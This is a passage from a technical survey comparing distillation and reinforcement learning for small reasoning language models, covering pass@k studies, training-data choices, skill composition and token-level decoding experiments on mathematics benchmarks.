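Javaheri and colleagues also distilled the models they tested. Reinforcement learning worked better than distillation in seven of eight models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, as well as at 32 billion. DeepSeek and Alibaba found the opposite, and differences in the experiments explain much of the conflict.

The amount of teacher text differed greatly between studies. In the tests up to 8 billion parameters, Javaheri and colleagues used the same questions for both methods and trained the distilled students once on one teacher solution to each. The question set for the weaker models had about 8,000 problems, so their students trained on roughly a hundredth as much teacher text as R1's students. With reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each problem, so the two methods did not use equal compute. Giving the 0.5-billion-parameter student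 three or eight solutions per question did not help it, so more solutions to the same few problems may not be enough for a very small student.

They also used a weaker teacher, usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SimpleRL-Zoo. When they replaced it with the much stronger reasoning model Qwen3-14B, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 80% to 54%. The likely reason is that their tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, which removes most of the benefit of learning to reason at length. On GSM8K, where short answers suffice, the student lost fewer than six points, but on MATH-500 its score fell by half.

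The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. Javaheri and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter models, the DAPO model and R1's student. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% on the three easier tests and the student 91.4%, but the student's published score on AIME 2024 is 23 points higher. The student scored 90.2% on MATH-500 in this comparison and 94.3% in DeepSeek's tests, so the token limit may have lowered its scores by more than the 2.2 points separating the two models' averages.

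The result also depends on the base model. Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base of R1's 7-billion-parameter student, gained more from distillation, scoring 84.7% compared with 79.3% after reinforcement learning. As in the experiments by Shao and colleagues, reinforcement learning strengthened its tendency to write Python code that it cannot run. Distillation removed this tendency because the teacher's solutions contained no code. Llama 3.1 8B showed the largest difference in the other direction, scoring 65% after reinforcement learning and 37% after distillation.

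Javaheri and colleagues combined distillation with reinforcement learning on five models, none larger than 3 billion parameters, and the combination worked best on all five. Distilling first added less than two points over reinforcement learning alone for the Qwen models, but six to seven points for Llama and Gemma models. Distillation can give a model its first successes, which reinforcement learning then makes more frequent. The Qwen models may have needed this less because they already solved many of the problems.

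### Small students and long solutions

Distillation can also make a small model worse. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten instruct models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions, and the standard model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. The table shows each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

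| Student | Trained on long solutions | Trained on short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long solutions. The smaller differences could be noise, since each student answered each problem only once and AIME has just 30 problems. But this pattern appears in both model families.

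A stronger teacher did not always produce a better student. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 33.5% after learning from the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which is better at math than QwQ-32B-Preview. For the two smallest Qwen models, a standard teacher with 3 billion parameters worked better than one with 72 billion.

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9% when trained on one part long solutions to four parts short ones, higher than with either kind alone. Li and colleagues suggest that small student models lack knowledge of the subject. In support of this, training on long solutions lowered the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics much less than that of the general model of the same size.

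Other results suggest that models this small can learn long reasoning. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from about a hundred times as many samples and scored 28.9% on AIME 2024. Qwen3-0.6B, which had both stages of Alibaba's distillation, scores 77.6% on MATH-500 in thinking mode and 55.2% in non-thinking mode. A few thousand long solutions may teach a small student the style but not the method. Li and colleagues found that the tokens whose ranking changed most after training were mainly stylistic ones such as "wait" and "But".

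Students can also copy the length of a teacher's reasoning without learning when length is needed. R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1, under 7,000 on the easier competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It learned to vary length this way during reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final result. The models distilled by Boizard and colleagues lost this ability when most of their shuffled training examples were long.

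### What OpenThoughts found about training data

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which teacher data works best. In most of them, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and changed one step of the data preparation at a time. The project's successive models show how much the data matters when the student's size stays the same.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 |
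|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

With 17,000 examples, the programming score was nine points lower than before training. It recovered at 114,000 and then rose well above its starting point. The subject of the examples contributes to this dip. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averages 17.3% on the project's three programming tests. Training on 31,600 examples from the best source of mathematics questions lowered this to 12.4%, while the best source of programming questions raised it to 27.5%. A small distilled model can therefore improve in mathematics while getting worse at programming.

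The last two models in the table used similar amounts of data, yet OpenThinker3 scores 15 points higher on AIME 2025. Several choices contributed.

- **Teacher:** QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although it scored lower on the tests itself.
- **Repeated answers:** Asking the teacher for up to 16 answers to each question enlarged the data set and improved the student considerably.
- **Question sources:** Using one or two good sources worked better than mixing many. For programming questions, *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, an anonymous version of the same paper, reports an overall average of 41.3% with the best two sources and 36.4% with the best 16.
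- **Question difficulty:** Selecting questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, helped more than older filtering methods.
- **Wrong answers:** None of the methods for removing doubtful teacher answers improved the student significantly.

The last result suggests that much of what the student learns is how to work through a problem, which a solution can demonstrate even if its final answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, depends completely on checking final answers correctly.

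### What the teacher contributes

A teacher doesn't have to be larger than its student. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family. Reinforcement learning raised the model's MATH-500 score from 62.6% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning the original model on its own correct solutions raised its score only to 63.4%, but fine-tuning it on correct solutions from the copy trained by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%. The copy had found better ways of writing solutions, and the original model gained almost all of the benefit by training on them.

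A teacher must first be trained to find the solutions that a small model learns from, and larger models have been far better at finding them on hard problems. After DeepSeek trained both models with reinforcement learning, the 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero scored 31 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Zero on AIME 2024 and 21 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Their base models also differed in pretraining, so size may not account for the whole gap. A useful teacher can also be much smaller than R1, as QwQ-32B's success in that role shows.

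Kim, Shrestha and colleagues call comparing the two methods an "apples-to-oranges comparison". Reinforcement learning can use only what the model already has, while distillation adds something from outside. They suspect that R1's 800,000 samples gave its student models new mathematical knowledge as well as better reasoning habits. A student's accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show whether distillation also widens the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

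DeepSeek similarly recommends distillation as the economical way to make a capable small model, but says that progress beyond existing abilities may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. R1's 32-billion-parameter student shows that a model of that size can do much of the reasoning that a far larger model developed, but it doesn't show that the larger model was unnecessary, because the larger model generated the student's training text.

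## Whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems its base model cannot

Reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own attempts, so it might do no more than raise the success rate on problems the base model already solves occasionally. Single-attempt scores cannot show whether this is so, but pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can when k is large. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than its base model when both get hundreds of attempts at each one.

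### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues ran this test in mathematics on five base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared each with a version that other teams had trained by GRPO, including the SimpleRL-Zoo models and *DAPO*'s 32-billion-parameter model. The six test sets ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024. Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Each model had 128 attempts at each problem in most of the larger sets and 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

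With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than the base models. Their lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. The *DAPO* model and another strong model, Oat-Zero-7B, initially led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but also lost their leads. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics problems with images and in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the unit tests.

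The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of 51 LiveCodeBench problems, a standard 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

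Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics. They kept another 821 for testing.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
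| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 barely fell. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. The decline is not inevitable, since three of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model on the test problems at k = 256. However, none raised pass@256 on those problems by a full point.

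A trained model's attempts are also more alike, so repeating them helps less. When Yue and colleagues increased the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### Lucky guesses and familiar text

A base model might reach right answers through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of them, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions to five of six problems, with a seventh too unclear to judge. The trained model had sound solutions to four of six. Both models therefore solved most of these problems through sound reasoning at least once, though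 the AIME sample is tiny.

They then measured how surprising the base model would find the trained model's text. The measure, perplexity, is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

for a response of T tokens to problem x. A perplexity of 1.25 means that the model gave the tokens a (geometric) average probability of 80%. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled text that the base model was already likely to write.

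The perplexity evidence is weaker than the pass@k curves because it comes from 16 responses by each model to each of two AIME problems, and because an average over tokens can miss one decisive step. If the base model gave one token in a 1,000-token solution a one-in-a-million chance, that token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write the solution.

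By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. They attribute this to reasoning patterns that came from R1. Alibaba's pass@64 scores for Qwen3-8B also favour distillation, but only by one problem on each AIME exam. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning mainly reduces the variety of wrong solutions, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the kind of training used in ordinary distillation, adds variety among right ones.

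Most of the highest-scoring small reasoning models were distilled, so even if reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what its base model can solve, that limit would not apply to them.

### Counting only sound reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k overstates base models' ability. Guessing is a concern at the largest k, since 1,024 random guesses on an AIME problem would include the correct answer about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct.

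They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the *DAPO* model trained from it, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each chain several times. With more attempts, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024, whether one check or all of them had to judge a chain correct. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC, because the base model solved the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. Training did not improve CoT-pass@k on Minerva Math either.

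The AIME result depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on hard problems by hand, but the judge also graded each chain of reasoning for completeness. Part of the gap could therefore come from correct base-model solutions that failed because they skipped steps.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that a sound chain of reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and an unsound one with probability β, where α is larger. If a share p of the chains is sound, the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. With large groups, GRPO then gives sound chains an average advantage of (α − μ)/σ and unsound ones (β − μ)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For example, with p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the advantages are +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common, even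 though the reward depends only on the answer.

The argument is correct under its assumptions, but it does not conflict with Yue and colleagues' conclusion. When p is zero, the model produces no sound chains to reinforce, so the theorem explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, not how it first appears. Training on answers also leaves many flaws in place. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own run of the *DAPO* recipe, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

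### Where the range of solutions narrows

A trained model could lose solutions because it can no longer carry them out or because it no longer starts them. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these possibilities using Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure what share of them a model finds. They grouped the solutions by their "entrance", the first number and first operation, which is "4 ×" in both examples.

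They trained Qwen2.5-3B with Proximal Policy Optimization and tested saved copies on 150 new puzzles, with 320 attempts at each.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

The number of puzzles the model could solve rose and then fell during training. Much of the early gain probably came from learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format. From step 50 to step 275, the model solved no new puzzles, and 33 that it had solved earlier stayed unsolved even with 2,048 attempts each. Yet its pass@256 at the end was still higher than the base model's. Reinforcement learning can therefore appear to expand or reduce the range of problems a model can solve, depending on which earlier checkpoint is used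 for comparison. In a public GRPO run on the instruct version of the same model, pass@256 also fell, from 75.0% at step 25 to 62.1% at step 450.

Most of the change occurred at the beginning of a solution. Zhou and Li gave saved copies of the model from steps 25 and 275 the same 1,530 valid solutions and compared the probabilities each copy assigned to each token. Between those steps, the typical token before the first operation became about 90 times less likely, compared with 1.3 times for the typical token after it.

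The researchers also supplied the entrance by starting the response with words such as "Let me try: 4 ×". At step 275, this raised the share of attempts that completed a solution with the chosen entrance from 1.8% to 21.2%. The share with the same help was only 11.3% at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it no longer started. The model had used 28 entrances at step 50 that it never used successfully in 320 attempts at step 275. When given those entrances, it completed a solution 52.9% of the time.

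This happens because reinforcement learning updates only on what the model samples. An opening that does slightly worse at first becomes rarer, so it produces fewer successes to reinforce and becomes rarer still. Zhou and Li partly reversed the process by blending some of the later layers of the step-275 model with the same layers from step 50. The share of solutions found rose from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss in pass@1.

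The same narrowing appears in ordinary mathematics. One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given this year's final count. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model worked backwards from that count in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. Its SimpleRL-Zoo version never did so in 64 attempts, and mostly set up an equation instead. Its accuracy did not fall on this problem, but on a harder one the abandoned method might be the only one that works.

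Not every training recipe has the same effect on reach. Zhou and Li averaged scores over six mathematics benchmarks for these 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | 37.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning | 51.0 | 76.0 |
| R1 student | 52.6 | 79.5 |
| OLMo 3 after fine-tuning on examples | 44.7 | 78.1 |
| OLMo 3 after preference training as well | 50.8 | 78.4 |
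| OLMo 3 after reinforcement learning as well | 61.3 | 82.8 |

Reinforcement learning applied directly to the Qwen base model left pass@64 almost unchanged. In OLMo 3, where it followed two other stages of training, it raised pass@64 by more than four points. The OLMo 3 result comes from a single training run that also used a different model family and different data, so we can't tell which difference was responsible for the gain.

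### Problems that base models fail

Base models given 1,024 attempts solve nearly everything on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, which leaves a trained model little room to show new abilities. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore built a test from problems that models fail to solve.

1. They collected 53,682 problems from two public training sets and removed those with formats that answer checkers often misjudge.
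2. They kept problems that R1's 7-billion-parameter student failed in 16 attempts, and took a random sample of these.
3. They kept only problems for which one of two much stronger OpenAI models reproduced the official answer.
4. They gave the remaining 184 problems to 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, with 1,024 attempts at each.

There were 181 problems that at least one model failed, and 41 that all 11 of the models treated as starting points for further training failed. Their median difficulty, as judged by GPT-5, was 4 on a ten-point scale, so these are not exceptionally hard problems for people.

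The table shows how many of the problems that a starting model had failed its trained version then solved in 1,024 attempts.

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Failed at the start | Then solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 student 1.5B | DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| R1 student 1.5B | Nemotron, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| R1 student 1.5B | Nemotron, version 2 | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
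| R1 student 7B | Skywork-OR1 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

The two Nemotron models come from Nvidia's ProRL project. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, and suggested that earlier studies had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of task. Wen and colleagues point out that the paper reported new reasoning patterns but also losses in pass@k. On *MATH-Beyond*, the longer training of version 2 added only two solved problems. This is a narrow test of ProRL's claim, because it covers only mathematics, where the starting model had already learned from R1.

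Even the small gains may overstate what reinforcement learning added. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and a 64% chance of solving it in a second batch of 1,024. The starting models would therefore probably solve some of their "failed" problems on a second run, and the reported rates do not subtract this. Gains of 5% to 10% could be partly or wholly due to chance. Skywork-OR1's 21% gain is harder to explain by chance, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the model benefited from training designed to keep its attempts varied.

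The distilled models gained far more, but the comparison is not clean, because Alibaba used different base models and much more extensive training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also suspect that the training data resembled their test problems. The results still show that models of this size can learn to solve most of these problems, but the reinforcement learning runs lacked a way to find the solutions.

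### Combining old skills into new ones

A new ability may consist of familiar steps in a new combination. Suppose a model always carries out single steps correctly but connects one step to the next correctly only 10% of the time. It would solve a problem with six such connections about once in a million attempts. If training on problems with one connection raised that rate to 90%, the model would solve the longer problem 53% of the time without having learned any new step.

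In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on functions that change a string of letters, which they invented so that the model could not have seen them in pretraining. The model first learned the individual functions and then received reinforcement learning on combinations of them. It learned to predict the results of combinations it had not seen, including some with more functions than any in its training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by composing old ones.

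*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports a second controlled experiment, which directly measured which problems a model could solve. The researchers pretrained a small model on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The resulting model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

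Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on Countdown also solved puzzles with more numbers and used solution structures absent from training. The models learned to combine two sub-calculations of similar size before they learned long one-sided chains, and they remained unreliable on some of those chains.

Training a model on separate skills often does not teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach pairs of mathematical skills separately. Accuracy on the individual skills often passed 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that training on separate skills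 did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, although training on combined tasks did improve the separate skills.

Even when reinforcement learning trains a model on combinations of skills, the model may first need to have seen examples of such combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of small algebra problems, using each result in the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. The same training brought no improvement if the model had seen only single problems, although it had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that string functions are easier to combine by chance, which would give reinforcement learning some early successes to reinforce.

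*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. The table shows average accuracy on chains of three problems.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8B | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14B | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30B | 58.5 | 78.4 |

The 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs scores nearly as high as the 14-billion-parameter model trained on single problems. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, so they measure reliability and do not show whether the larger model could have solved the same chains with more attempts.

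### Agents that search over several turns

Some tasks cannot be solved in one step, however often a model tries. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent (a model that acts through tools) has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can make up to T tool calls.

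Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the same 200 questions, one by GRPO and the other by imitating expert search sequences. Each model then had 64 attempts at 100 questions of each type, with up to five searches per attempt except in mathematics, where there was no search tool.

| Questions | Starting model solved | After GRPO | Gained / lost | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 84 | 3 / 3 | 89 |
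| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 / 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 / 1 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO model did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% compared with 36.3%). It overtook the starting model at about four attempts and had its largest lead at 64, the reverse of the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

The numbers are small, although Zhai and colleagues treat this as an expansion of ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training did not include, three problems were gained and three were lost. The difference between the two training methods is better supported. On the dependent searches, only the GRPO model solved nine of the questions and only the imitation model solved one, and a split at least this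 uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

The GRPO model also kept its variety, averaging 45.5 different search sequences per question, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 14.7 for the imitation model. Fine-tuning on examples therefore does not always expand what a model can do. In this case, the examples showed one expert search sequence per question, and the model copied it. When Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on Countdown solutions, it found 47% of all solutions after training with one example solution per puzzle and 77% with eight.

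### Adding hints where every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to give GRPO a way to learn from problems on which every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, and then trained it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level. Each model went through three such rounds.

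Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. In total, the curriculum models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed, but no longer solved 38 that the starting models had.

The starting scores look far too low, however. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solved 3.3% of AIME 2025 problems in one attempt and only 10% in 256 attempts. Prucs and colleagues measured 50% for the same model with one attempt. Short output limits or errors in reading the answers could produce such low scores. If so, some of the gains may come from learning to finish within the limit or use the right format. The paper's tables also give two different figures, 67.0% and 60.4%, for the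 same trained model's pass@1 on MATH-500. The design makes sense, but these numbers do not establish how well it works. Even with reliable numbers, it would not show that reinforcement learning alone lets a model solve problems its base model cannot, because it relies on a teacher.

### What the disagreement depends on

The difficulty of the training problems explains part of the conflict. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, training can only make it more reliable on that problem. If it never succeeds, training has no success to reinforce. Problems that it solves very rarely, or whose parts it can solve, fall between these extremes. Prakash and Buvanesh's graph experiment is the clearest case, because medium-sized graphs supplied the first successes. The composition experiments worked similarly. SimpleRL-Zoo trained on GSM8K and MATH, where its stronger base models often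 succeeded from the start, so there was little pressure to find anything new.

Longer training gives a model time to build on its first successes, but in the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Zhou and Li it also eliminated rare solutions. It is therefore more likely to help a model solve problems its base model cannot if the model's attempts stay varied and its training problems stay near the limit of its ability. ProRL's additional training on a mixture of tasks fits this idea, though its small gain on *MATH-Beyond* is not strong support.

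Reinforcement learning also needs a first success on problems the model initially fails. Easier versions of a task, examples of short combinations and a few teacher solutions can all help provide one, while ordinary GRPO relies on the model finding a right answer by chance. Wen and colleagues saw right answers become more common during training among the training problems that Qwen2.5-32B had failed in 64 attempts, so chance is sometimes enough. But a model that fails 64 times can still have a success rate of up to 4.6%, so it may have been able to solve many of those problems before training.

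The two sides also use different standards for what counts as new. Yue and colleagues look for solutions that the base model would not produce in a practical number of attempts, and they find almost none on standard mathematics benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues count new combinations of known skills, and find such combinations in tasks designed to require them. Both results can be right, because the mathematics benchmarks may contain few problems that a base model can solve in parts but almost never as a whole.

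### Small reasoning models beside larger models

All these studies compare a model with its own starting point. None reports a small reasoning model's pass@1 and pass@k alongside a larger standard model's pass@k on the same problems. The studies by Zhou and Li and by Mayilvahanan and colleagues come closest, because they include results for larger base models.

| Test | Attempts | Small reasoning model | Larger base model |
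|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 64 | R1 student 7B, 79.5% | Qwen2.5-14B, 77.4% |
| *MATH-Beyond*, 181 problems | 1,024 | R1 student 1.5B, 66 solved | Qwen3-8B, 65 solved |
| *MATH-Beyond*, 181 problems | 1,024 | Qwen3-4B, at least 66 solved | Qwen3-8B, 65 solved |

In the first comparison, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 2.1 points higher than a base model twice its size. That lead is too small to rely on, because the average gives AIME's 30 problems the same weight as benchmarks with hundreds, and the larger model could erase it by solving four more AIME problems. Reinforcement learning left the larger model's pass@64 unchanged, so it did not help that model catch up.

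The *MATH-Beyond* counts of solved problems come from subtracting each model's failures from 181. R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student solved as many problems as a base model about five times its size, even though the selection had removed problems that R1's 7-billion-parameter student solved easily. Qwen3-4B solved 66 problems that its base model had failed. It probably also solved many of the 69 that its base model could solve, so it very likely solved more in total than the 8-billion-parameter base model.

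The small models in these comparisons therefore keep their advantage even when the larger model gets many attempts. But the larger models have only two to five times as many parameters, and they were not trained to follow instructions, so some of their failures may come from poorly formed answers. The results also give only totals, so they do not show whether each model solved problems that the other could not.

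Ma and colleagues tested a standard model with many attempts, but it was the same size as the reasoning model. The most striking gap in the published scores is on ZebraLogic, between Qwen3-14B in thinking mode and Qwen3-235B without thinking. Alibaba's report does not show how many of the puzzles the larger model would solve with 64 attempts at each.

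## What changes in the text when a base model is trained to reason

To learn which changes in a model's writing account for the gains from reasoning training, researchers have altered a base model's text as the model writes it, one kind of change at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's advantage this reproduces. Counts of solved problems measure the gains but don't identify which changes caused them.

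Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025. They applied GRPO to Qwen3-4B-Base without first training it on example solutions. With up to 8,192 tokens per attempt, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem", and its answers averaged 6,504 tokens, up from 3,248. It used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3. Any of these habits might cause the improvement or merely accompany it.

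### Borrowing the trained model's choices

The main test combines the two models in a decoder called RL-Replace.

1. Both models read the problem and the answer so far, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. The decoder compares the two models' most probable tokens.
3. If these are the same, the base model samples the next token in the usual way.
4. If they differ, the decoder writes the trained model's most probable token.
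5. Both models continue from the extended text.

Zhang and colleagues measure the effect of each intervention by the share of the training gain it recovers:

R = (pass@1 with the intervention − pass@1 of the base model) / (pass@1 of the trained model − pass@1 of the base model)

The hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4%, so it recovered about 91% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 109%. Only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model, but these tokens affect the text that follows because the base model continues from each one. The hybrid's answers were nearly as long as the trained model's. On MATH-500, the method recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain in three pairs of models, one from the Llama family.

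Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and found that three-quarters of the borrowed tokens only changed ordinary wording. A few changed the course of the solution. One problem was to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. Two of the base model's answers were 118, the sum of these numbers, which counts (0, 0) twice because it belongs to both families. When the hybrid reached 118, the base model's most probable token would have started a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check itself and arrived at 117.

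*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. Reinforcement learning left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in the *DAPO* model, and at more than 98% in the SimpleRL-Zoo model. When the team swapped tokens in the opposite direction, inserting a small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers, accuracy fell to the base model's level.

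### "Alright" and "Wait"

Every hybrid answer to the AIME problems began with "Alright", so Zhang and colleagues tested how much that word alone contributed. They also tried inserting "Wait" by fixed rules, without using the trained model during generation.

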